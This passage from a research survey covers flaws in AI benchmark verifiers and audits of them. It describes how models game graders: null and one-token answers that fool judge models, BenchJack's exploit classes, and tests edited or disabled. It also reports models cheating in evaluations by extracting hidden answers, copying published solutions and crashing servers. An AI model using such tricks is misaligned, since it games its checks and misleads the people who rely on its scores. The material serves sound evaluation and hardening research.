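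Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to the whole leaderboard in *UTBoost*. GPT-4o wrote new tests, and two of the researchers reviewed every case where an agent's patch and the developers' patch gave different results. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests, although human reviewers had approved all 500 tasks. Of the 584 patches that had passed those tests, 92 were wrong.

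UTBoost also found a fault in the parser that reads test results from a log. When a log entry ran over two lines, the parser could read a comment as the name of a test. Repairing the parser exposed 79 wrong patches, and repairing both the parser and the tests exposed 169. Eleven of the 45 systems on the leaderboard changed rank. Amazon's agent had led with 55.0%, ahead of another agent, devlo, with 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost credit for seven tasks and devlo for three, so both ended at 53.6%.

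The two studies differ considerably on how inflated the scores were. UTBoost lowered the score of OpenHands, an agent that appears in both studies, by 1.2 points, whereas the three agents in the PatchDiff study lost about 6 points on average. An audit can find only the errors that its oracle detects. UTBoost used its own generated tests and a better parser but did not add the projects' other test files, so its count of wrong patches is best read as a minimum.

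Large gains survived the stronger tests. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version of the benchmark, Yu and colleagues' tests changed the rank of 18 of 44 systems. But the weakest system, built on an early ChatGPT model, stayed at 0.33%, and the strongest fell from 48.33% to 46.33%, so the 48-point gap between them shrank by only 2 points. At the top of SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the 0.8-point lead disappeared. Weak tests of this kind can easily change which of two similar systems ranks higher, but they explain little of the difference between an early system and a late one.

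### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of failures rather than passes. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported.

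The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details missing from the description. For example, the tests for one task in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function named `get_annotation`, so a patch that solves the problem with a function of another name fails immediately. In another 26 tasks, the tests were too broad and checked for features beyond those described. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The remaining 7 tasks had other problems.

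These flaws make the verifier reject correct solutions, so they are failures of completeness, whereas PatchDiff and UTBoost found that it accepted incorrect ones. The findings are compatible because each audit could detect only one kind of error, either false positives among passing patches or false negatives among failures. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI chose tasks on which its model did badly. But even if the other 362 tasks were flawless, the 82 flawed tasks would be 16% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5–10%.

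OpenAI also found that some of the solutions had been in models' training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that this parameter had appeared around Django 4.1, so its training data evidently covered the project's later history.

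To look for such memorization more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so in the strongest cases a judge model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and a patch when given little more than the task's ID number.

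Narrow tests and memorised solutions can together produce a gain. Suppose two models fix the Pylint problem equally well, but only one passes because it remembers the name `get_annotation`. Its higher score reflects a higher TPR, since its correct answers happen to take the form that the tests require. OpenAI reports evidence that models are more likely to solve problems they saw in training, and concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect such exposure. This conclusion is plausible, but OpenAI did not estimate how many of the latest six points came from exposure.

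### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, but its tests had similar problems. Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, reports that an audit found 8% false positives and 25% false negatives in SWE-bench Pro. VentureBeat gives the figures as 8.5% and 24%. It says Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran 10 model configurations three times on each task, and had a judge model decide whether the patches actually worked. The error rates for DeepSWE's own verifiers were 0.3% and 1.1%.

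The company had an interest in this result, and its oracle was itself a language model. The sample was also smaller than it looks, because up to 900 patches per benchmark were checked against only 30 sets of tests. If the verifier rejected 24% of every system's correct patches, no system could score above 76%, yet the best score on the public tasks reached 80.3%. Either the 30 tasks were worse than average, or the strongest systems were better at writing patches that passed the tests.

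OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates this to July 8, 2026. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then ran tests and read the project's code for each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately. The review by agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

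Many tests were again too strict, but this time others covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete patches could pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with only 4.1% through the agents' route. Weak tests may be harder to notice than strict ones because nobody complains when an incomplete patch passes.

Before the audit, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Broken tasks cannot explain most of that gain. Even if the later model passed every broken task, it passed at least 72% of the others, while the earlier model passed at most 33%. Copying could explain part of the gain. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

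### Answer matchers for mathematics

Auditors can check answer matchers more cheaply, without experts. They can take a correct answer and rewrite it in a way that cannot change its meaning, such as adding a full stop. A matcher that rejects the new version is wrong. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) applied 43 changes, some of which did alter the meaning, to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four matchers.

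| Matcher | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Inputs with any verdict | Accepts answers off by one, from 10,000 upward |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify, set to plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | Never |
| math-verify, set to LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | Never |
| Cascade of text, number and symbol comparisons | 87.3% | 87.3% | Always |
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% | Never |

The top two rows show the same software with different settings, which gave different verdicts on half of the equivalent pairs. A model's score could therefore rise because someone changed a setting. With math-verify set to LaTeX, the usual typesetting language for formulas, 93% of the failures came from spaces, line breaks and punctuation rather than difficult mathematics. These percentages don't show how many correct answers a benchmark wrongly rejects, because models don't produce all these variants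 equally often.

The cascade never rejected an equivalent answer that it could read, but it crashed on the rest. It also accepted some wrong answers, because it accepts any number within 0.01% of the key. It therefore rejects 1,001 when the answer is 1,000 but accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. It accepted 16% of the off-by-one answers that Xin tried, but that average would mislead almost anyone who used it, because the rate is zero on a benchmark with small answers and 100% on one with large answers.

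### Changes that nobody asked for

Agents that operate software can do what a user asked while causing damage elsewhere. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tests whether the verifiers in two benchmarks detect such damage. AppWorld simulates everyday apps such as payment services, and WorkArena has agents fill in forms on the business platform ServiceNow. Abrich edited correct runs by hand and inspected the stored data before calling the verifier.

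The two verifiers rejected 252 of 261 runs with missing or incorrect work. The other 9 were harmless because the field that the edit left out already had the right value. But the verifiers often accepted runs that made additional changes. In one AppWorld task, an agent has to request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The tests match each new request to a person but don't count the requests, so a run that charges one coworker twice passes. Abrich repeated the last action in 48 tasks and confirmed six false positives of this kind, all from two of the 16 templates that generate the tasks. Counting the new records fixed all six without rejecting any correct run.

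WorkArena checks for unrequested changes with a script in the web page that sets a warning flag when someone edits a field outside the task, but submitting the form usually loads a new page and erases the flag. When the verifier was called once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs that filled in an extra field. When it ran after every step, it caught most such edits but still missed text fields and links to other records if the agent filled them in last.

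Abrich doesn't estimate how common these errors are, because the edits came from reading the verifiers' code. The 3/n rule assumes independent checks, but in this study tasks from the same template nearly always got the same verdict. If all 48 AppWorld tasks had come out clean, counting each as an independent check would have given a bound of 6%, but because they came from 16 templates, the defensible bound would have been about 17%.

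Other audits of AppWorld disagree about how many of its passes are sound. Abrich cites a study by Gao and Zhou that re-examined 220 successful runs and found evidence against none of them, which by the 3/n rule would put the share of wrong passes below about 1.4%. Another study, which checked the state of the apps more often during each run, reclassified 17 of 142 successes (12%) as failures. Neither study looked for changes outside the task, and a clean sample rules out only the kinds of error that an audit can detect.

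### Automating the audit

Expert audits are slow, and language models can now do part of the work. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present BenchGuard, which gives a model each task's instructions, reference solution, verifier code and software environment description. In a single prompt, BenchGuard instructs the model to check these for inconsistencies, merge problems that one fix would resolve, and cite evidence for each remaining problem. People then review the list. BenchGuard mainly audits the task itself and doesn't need agents' answers, though it can also use programs that agents have written.

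The audit found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, that the benchmark's creators confirmed. In one task, the instructions name one data file but the reference solution reads a different one. In another, the instructions require drugs to be given in a chemical notation called SMILES, but the verifier checks for their ordinary names, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

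A fairer test of accuracy uses defects that other people found first. Experts had revised 17 of 50 tasks in BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, and Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 issues. Five models together identified 20 of the issues exactly (83.3%) for under $15, while the best single model identified 13. Using several models clearly helps, but with only 24 issues, their combined true detection rate could plausibly be from about 63% to 95%.

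The false alarm rate is unknown. The five models reported 383 findings on the 50 tasks, including duplicates. On the tasks that the experts had revised, 23% to 47% of each model's findings matched a revision exactly. Some of the unmatched findings are real defects that the experts missed. For example, all five models flagged a reference solution that silently drops two samples that the instructions don't mention. Tu and colleagues sorted through the unmatched findings in under an hour and kept five as strong candidates. They have not yet tried BenchGuard on benchmarks like SWE-bench, in which models repair whole software projects.

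### Answers that no system has given yet

Most of these audits depend on answers that already exist. UTBoost could generate tests only for tasks that at least one agent had passed, which left out 18% of SWE-bench Verified. AppWorld released 8,190 runs by early agents, of which 1,277 passed. Re-grading all of those passes would have found no duplicate payment requests, even though the verifier would have accepted a duplicate in all three of the dinner tasks. Agents sometimes repeated a request, but only in runs that failed, and the affected tasks were not in the part of the benchmark that these agents attempted.

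Even a larger sample can miss a rare error in the verifier. If one wrong answer in a thousand uses a trick that always passes, an audit of 300 wrong answers has a 74% chance of containing no example of it. A later system may use the trick far more often. To find such an error before that happens, auditors have to construct wrong answers themselves, as Abrich did, or have another system search for them.

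## Adversarial tests: trying to pass without doing the task

The easiest wrong answers to construct contain no work on the task: an empty reply, the output of an agent that does nothing, or the same fixed text for every task. If a verifier accepts them, either the verifier or the task is faulty. This test needs no oracle and costs almost no money.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returns only empty responses. On τ-bench-Airline, where agents handle requests from an airline's customers, it passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some requests are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the verifier counts an empty response to these as a success. Leaving the booking unchanged is arguably right, but an agent can do this without knowing the airline's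 rules. An agent could therefore raise its score on this benchmark by giving up more often.

Zhu and colleagues also compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has two main criteria. A benchmark has task validity if a system can solve its tasks exactly when it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity if the verifier passes an attempt exactly when the system has solved the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

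On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them. KernelBench has models write programs for graphics chips and compares each program's output with a reference program's on random inputs. It overestimated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because the inputs covered too little. For example, ReLU, a common function in neural networks, returns 0 for every negative number, so a program that always returns 0 passes if all the test inputs are negative.

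Constant answers have also fooled judge models. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same response to every question, a text designed to mislead the judge rather than an empty reply. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares each answer with another model's, the null model won 86.5% of the comparisons after a correction for length. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, high enough to top the rankings at the time.

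A better test for verifiers of numerical results is a plausible answer that is known to be wrong. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took the reference outputs for 40 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific computing, and corrupted them in 780 ways, for example by scaling them, adding noise or shuffling rows. The verifiers for 35 tasks accepted no clearly wrong output. Four of the other five accepted outputs that were off by more than their stated precision allowed. The last one checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks even when the main results had been replaced with NaN ("not a number").

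### How BenchJack attacks a benchmark

Wang and colleagues, who described IQuest-Coder-V1's copied fixes, automated a more ambitious attack in May 2026. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent through three stages:

1. The agent surveys the harness. It finds the scripts that start an evaluation, the scoring code, the task files and any judge model, and notes every place where something produced by the tested system reaches the verifier.
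2. It scans the benchmark for eight classes of flaw, with help from standard code-analysis programs, and records where each flaw is, how severe it is and which tasks it affects.
3. It builds a submission meant to score as high as possible without solving anything, runs it, and improves it until it works on as many tasks as possible.

The submission must go through the benchmark's official entry point. It may use only information that a tested model could see and actions that the model could take. Without these rules the result would be trivial, since anyone can get full marks by editing the scoring code on their own computer.

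| Class of flaw | Example from the audit |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in the environment that the submission has just changed |
| Answers within reach | NetArena's public code repository contains 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Running the agent's text as code | AgentBench's verifier executes part of some answers as a program |
| Instructions to the judge model | WebArena puts the answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it starts and ends |
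| Weak text matching | WebArena accepts a long list of common answers if the right one is on it |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | MLE-bench does not count a submission as failed if it makes the scoring program crash |
| Trusting output that the agent can alter | FrontierSWE reads the final score from a file that the agent can write to |
| Excessive permissions | AgentBench gives one of its environments control over the host computer |

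BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and built a working exploit for each benchmark. The exploits achieved near-perfect scores on every benchmark except AgentBench, whose tasks are too varied for one exploit to cover. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. How many tasks a flaw affects matters more than the number of flaws, because a single flaw that affects every task is enough for a near-perfect score.

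The SWE-bench Verified harness restores the original test files before scoring but leaves in place other files that the submission added, and one of those can change the reported test results. Someone could check that every test is correct and still miss this. Copying the correct answers from NetArena's repository is also an exploit, but it is solution contamination rather than a false positive.

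Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired versions, the number of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still largely exploitable.

The four successes were AgentBench, WebArena, SWE-bench Pro and OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the exploitable share below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Wang and colleagues credit the original designs, which kept the agent's environment well isolated, scored deterministically and read results in a fixed format. They argue that no patch can help much if the agent and the verifier run in the same process. This is plausible, but they tried repeated rounds only on the four benchmarks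 that had already responded well, so their experiment doesn't show whether more rounds would have helped the others.

### Isolating the verifier

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested isolation and repeated repair separately. They first audited 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work at a command line. They told three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to look for shortcuts that would pass without solving the task, but did not show them the verifier's code.

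A judge model classified 75% of the 4,848 passing attempts as exploits and the rest as honest solutions. The exploits covered 409 tasks, 22% of the total. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, 47 of 89 tasks (53%) were exploitable. Zeng and colleagues checked the first 49 exploitable tasks by hand and found no mistakes by the judge.

Many tasks had several weaknesses. In one, an agent had to set up a virtual screen so that browser tests could run at three resolutions. Some agents instead installed empty packages with the right names, some started a dummy process, and some replaced the program that reports the resolutions. Blocking one of these exploits still leaves the other two available.

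The hardening method first moves the verifier into a fresh environment and copies over only the files that the task is supposed to produce. One model then attacks the task while able to see the verifier's code, and another repairs whatever the attack exploited. The method keeps a repair only if known honest solutions still pass, a model starting from scratch can still solve the task honestly, and a reviewer finds that the repair hasn't weakened the task's requirements. The cycle repeats for up to 15 rounds.

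A small model, GPT-5.6-Luna, hardened 102 Terminal-Bench tasks in this way. The stronger Claude Opus 5 then attacked each task three times under each of three conditions. The table compares the success rates of these attacks with that of Opus 5's honest attempts.

| Version of the tasks | Honest attempts | Attacks without hints | Attacks with published exploits as hints | Attacks with the verifier's code |
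|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Isolated verifier only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Repair rounds only | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Both | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Against an attacker who could read the code, neither measure did much alone, but together they cut the success rate by more than a third. This directly supports Wang and colleagues' view that repairs need isolation to work. The hardened verifiers are still far from sound, since an attacker with the code succeeded in 63% of attempts and broke 72% of the tasks at least once.

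Repeating the cycle also mattered. When Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks per task and then made a single repair, with the same checks, the attacker with the code still succeeded 83% of the time. In one task based on a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, each repair led to a different exploit. The attacker first disabled a comparison function that the tests relied on, then disabled its replacement, and later fabricated the expected answers and skipped tests.

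The checks on repairs protect completeness. Without them, the success rate of attacks with the code fell further, to 57.5%, but the success rate of honest attempts also fell, from 91% to 71%. A lower attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of a better verifier unless honest solutions still pass.

### Wrong patches that pass the tests

An attacker can write code that satisfies only the tests, without tampering with the harness. Rajan tried this on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each task, Rajan gave the attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the developers' fix, and told it not to reproduce that fix. It could propose up to three patches per task.

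Passing the tests doesn't make such a patch wrong, so Rajan compared each one with the developers' fix. Rajan removed exact copies, and a model then wrote a short program that ran both versions on 6 to 12 inputs and looked for differences. On 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%), a patch that passed the tests behaved differently from the developers' fix. One of these patches, for Django, set the required security variables only for the exact file names used in the test.

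Gupta and Joshi cite a figure of 28.5% from an earlier version of this study. Rajan has since found that on three of the 14 tasks behind that figure, the only patches that passed were the developers' own fix or trivial rewrites of it, so the attacker had solved those tasks by accident. This happened more often when Rajan withheld the 30 lines, and 31% of the passing "exploits" by the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 then matched the developers' fix. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes is often the right one, though the model may also have remembered the fix from its training data.

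The measured rate depends heavily on the attacker and on how strictly one defines a wrong patch:

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch that behaves differently | Same, on an input that the bug report mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

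The right-hand column is safer to rely on, because a patch that differs on some other input may be a valid alternative. Between 8% and 58% of the tasks count as exploitable, depending on the row and column, although the tests are the same throughout. The sample is also small and covers only 2 of the benchmark's 12 projects.

Expert repair does not necessarily close such gaps. Engineers spent 404 hours on a second version of SWE-bench Pro, in which they repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still found exploits for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. In one exploit, a program meant to rewrite database queries was just a table of the 16 queries in the tests. The same model found exploits for 9 of 112 tasks on DeepSWE and 2 of 62 on Terminal-Bench 4.1.

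### Near-empty answers and judge models

Judge models can accept answers that no person would. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, the correct reference answer and a response, and asked whether the response matched the reference. The responses were ten near-empty texts, including a blank space, a colon, the word "Solution" and the phrase "Thought process:", so every acceptance was a false positive. The questions came from five benchmarks, three of them in mathematics.

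| Judge | Near-empty answers accepted, average | Worst combination of answer and benchmark | Agreement with people on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| General-Verifier, trained as a judge | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| Master-RM-7B, retrained by Zhao and colleagues | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

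Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 12.4% on average and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect. Qwen2.5-72B scores nearly as high as GPT-4o on this measure, yet it accepts two thirds of the near-empty answers. Re-grading ordinary answers would have revealed little wrong with it.

The medium-sized Qwen judges did best, and the error rate rose again in the largest. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own answer instead of with the response. A test that removed the question from the prompt supports this. The average acceptance rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, which contains grade-school problems. It fell only from 62% to 50% on NaturalReasoning, which contains open-ended questions, where a judge often needs the question to decide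 whether two answers agree.

More deliberation does not reliably help. When the judges reasoned step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts, the average rate fell from 67% to 51% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 13% to 40% for Qwen2.5-7B. Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The resulting Master-RM models accepted almost none of the ten texts, even though none of the ten had appeared in the added data.

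Zhao and colleagues discovered the weakness when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge that supplied the reward. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). On 5,000 questions outside the training set, 94% of its outputs consisted only of "Thought Process:". The judge rated about 90% of its outputs correct, although the true success rate was close to zero.

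Such a collapse isn't inevitable. Gupta and Joshi describe later experiments on competition mathematics, from *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. *AdvJudge-Zero* replaces hand-picked phrases with an automatic search for short strings that flip a judge's verdict. These strings pushed the false positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark.

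That figure exaggerates the risk for ordinary answers, because the string replaced the whole response. A more realistic test added a string to the end of a plausible wrong answer. The acceptance rate was then 27.5 to 58% for judges based on Llama, and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma. These figures count an answer as accepted if any of several hundred strings worked, so an attacker with a single try would succeed less often.

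Retraining the judges on the discovered strings helped, but a new search found others that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The low rates for Master-RM likewise apply only to the ten texts that Zhao and colleagues tried.

### Exploitable but not exploited

An exploit built by an auditor does not change any score that a system has already earned, so someone could accept all of these findings and still defend existing scores. Rajan's results for DeepSWE support this defense. Although 9 of its 112 tasks were exploitable, Rajan found only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models (0.9%) to be wrong. That figure is a minimum, because Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it differed from the reference on a stated requirement and three reviews by models all found it wrong. Another audit, TestJack, used different models and a different rule, and rejected 43.5%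 of the passing DeepSWE runs it examined.

Ordinary attempts sometimes contain exploits. Rajan also checked patches from an open coding model's training data, which had been kept because they passed their tests. Model reviewers judged 60 of 873 (6.9%) to be wrong. One of these patches detected the random numbers that the tests used and returned answers from a stored table.

If systems often exploited weak tests, they should do unusually well on exploitable tasks. Across 134 systems submitted to SWE-bench, the pass rate was 28.6 points higher on the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on others of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arises because an attacker can exploit a task only if it can get some patch to pass, and tasks where that is possible tend to be easier for all systems. When Rajan accounted for this and combined three attack runs, a modest difference remained, which was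 unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014).

The objection is therefore a reason to trust many past scores, but it gives little reason to trust future gains. Whether a system exploits a flaw depends on the system, and some models have done so without any prompting. Known exploits can raise a score by no more than the share of tasks they work on. On DeepSWE, a system that used all nine would gain at most 8 points, so a 20-point gain would need some other cause. On SWE-bench Verified, the flaw in the harness could account for almost any gain.

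### What a failed attack establishes

That 8-point limit holds only if Rajan found all the exploits, and failing to find more doesn't prove there are none. For Terminal-Bench-Science, Rajan gave an attacking agent up to an hour per task and told it to try at least three kinds of attack without reading the tests. It failed on all 61 tasks it finished. If these count as independent trials, then by the 3/n rule the same attacker would probably succeed on fewer than 5% of similar tasks.

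The bound applies only to this attacker and this method. The corrupted outputs exposed five faulty verifiers in this benchmark, and the attacking agent finished four of the tasks with these verifiers without scoring on any. It was looking for shortcuts, whereas the faults were loose tolerances and results that the verifier never read.

An attacker with more information may also succeed where others failed. On the hardened Terminal-Bench tasks, giving Opus 5 the verifier's code raised its success rate from 12% to 63%. A verifier whose code is secret may therefore look much sounder than it is, and attacks could start to succeed if the code leaks or if a system learns from many rewards how the verifier behaves. A more capable attacker can have a similar effect, as happened with the change from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 5.5.

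Making only a few attempts per task makes these tests even less reliable. Across the three sets of tasks that Zeng and colleagues hardened, Opus 5 could originally exploit 295 tasks without hints. After hardening, it failed all three attempts on 201 of them. But an attack that works 30% of the time still fails three times in a row 34% of the time, so the same model can probably still exploit some of those 201 tasks.

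Reinforcement learning makes far more attempts than any of these audits. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training groups of cooperating AI agents in environments that the developers had already audited. The developers still had to merge 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments during the run. Some of the faults were broken tasks, and others exposed answers. The developers treated the training itself as the real test of the environments.

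## Transcripts of real evaluations: how the scores were earned

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and made three estimates of its ability from the same set of runs. The highest estimate was more than 20 times the lowest. They differed only in how METR counted the runs in which it had caught the model cheating.

METR was measuring the 50% time horizon. To do this, METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then fits a curve relating a model's success rate to those times. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, more often at shorter tasks and less often at longer ones.

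| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. The highest figure is well beyond the range its tasks can reliably measure. Leaving the runs out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The lowest figure depends heavily on how much of the cheating METR detected.

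Each treatment also depends on an assumption about how the model would have performed on those tasks without cheating, which nobody observed. Counting the runs as failures means assuming that it would always have failed. That is probably too harsh, so 11.3 hours would be an underestimate if METR had caught every case, but any cases it missed push the estimate up. Leaving the runs out means assuming that the model cheats as often on tasks it can do as on tasks it can't. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, this removes mainly runs that would have failed and makes the model look better than it is.

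METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the evaluation environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same harness, though it notes that prompts and task wording can affect the rate.

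METR instead judged GPT-5.6 Sol's ability from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research. This seems sensible, but it relies on the verifiers behind those other scores being sound.

### How often CAISI caught models cheating

CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, has a broader definition than METR's. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. It divides cheating into solution contamination and "grader gaming", its name for reward hacking that exploits a gap in the automated scoring.

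CAISI searched the transcripts of its past evaluations for both types:

| Benchmark | What the models did | Type | Share of runs, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found published solutions on the internet | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that only suited the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
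| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version | Crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. In each one, the model has to find a secret string, called a flag, by breaking into a system or analysing software. Competitors often publish their solutions afterwards. GPT-5 downloaded one of these published solutions and searched it for text in the flag format.

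In CVE-Bench, a model must exploit a known vulnerability in a server. One task called for a specially written request that would send the server into an infinite loop. GPT-4o instead sent the server an endless stream of random data, which made it stop responding. The verifier checked only whether the server was still responding, so it accepted the attack.

These averages hide large differences. The Cybench figure is based on four runs that CAISI detected, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, and at least nine other models had none. On SWE-bench Verified, all five cases of grader gaming came from o4-mini, so its rate was 1.0% of 498 tasks, while the other four models had none. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, so the problem was mainly in the tasks. A benchmark-wide rate of 0.2% would therefore be a poor guide to how much of a particular model's score to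 trust.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked tried to guess flags on Cybench, some in most of their attempts, and none guessed right. On SWE-bench Verified, models edited the test files, which had no effect because the harness restores them before scoring. A low rate of successful cheating can thus mean that many attempts failed. This is some evidence that the verifier is sound, because it rejected unusual wrong answers.

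### Why two audits of Cybench disagree

In July 2026 the security company Dreadnode reported a far higher rate on the same benchmark. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models from seven providers on 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty, three times with different instructions. They audited all 1,518 transcripts. In the runs with no instructions about cheating, models cheated in 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%). The average score was 41.5% with those passes and 26.1% without them. The only model that never cheated was an older DeepSeek model, which passed no tasks in this condition.

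Kouremetis and colleagues argue that CAISI's 0.3% greatly underestimated the problem. But CAISI's figure is a share of all runs, while Dreadnode's is a share of passes. Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes are 15.4% of all 506 runs, which makes the gap about 50-fold instead of more than 100-fold. That is still a large difference to explain.

CAISI and Dreadnode studied different models. CAISI analysed old transcripts, many from models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and found successful searches only in those of the two OpenAI models it describes as more recent and more capable. Dreadnode tested models from 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

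Dreadnode's agents also had easier access to the internet. They had dedicated tools to search the web and read pages, whereas CAISI's agents could reach it only by writing commands or Python code. Of the 167 runs in which Dreadnode's models cheated or tried to, 161 involved the web. Nobody had told the models not to use it, so many of these runs would not count as cheating under METR's definition, which requires a broken rule or an exploited bug.

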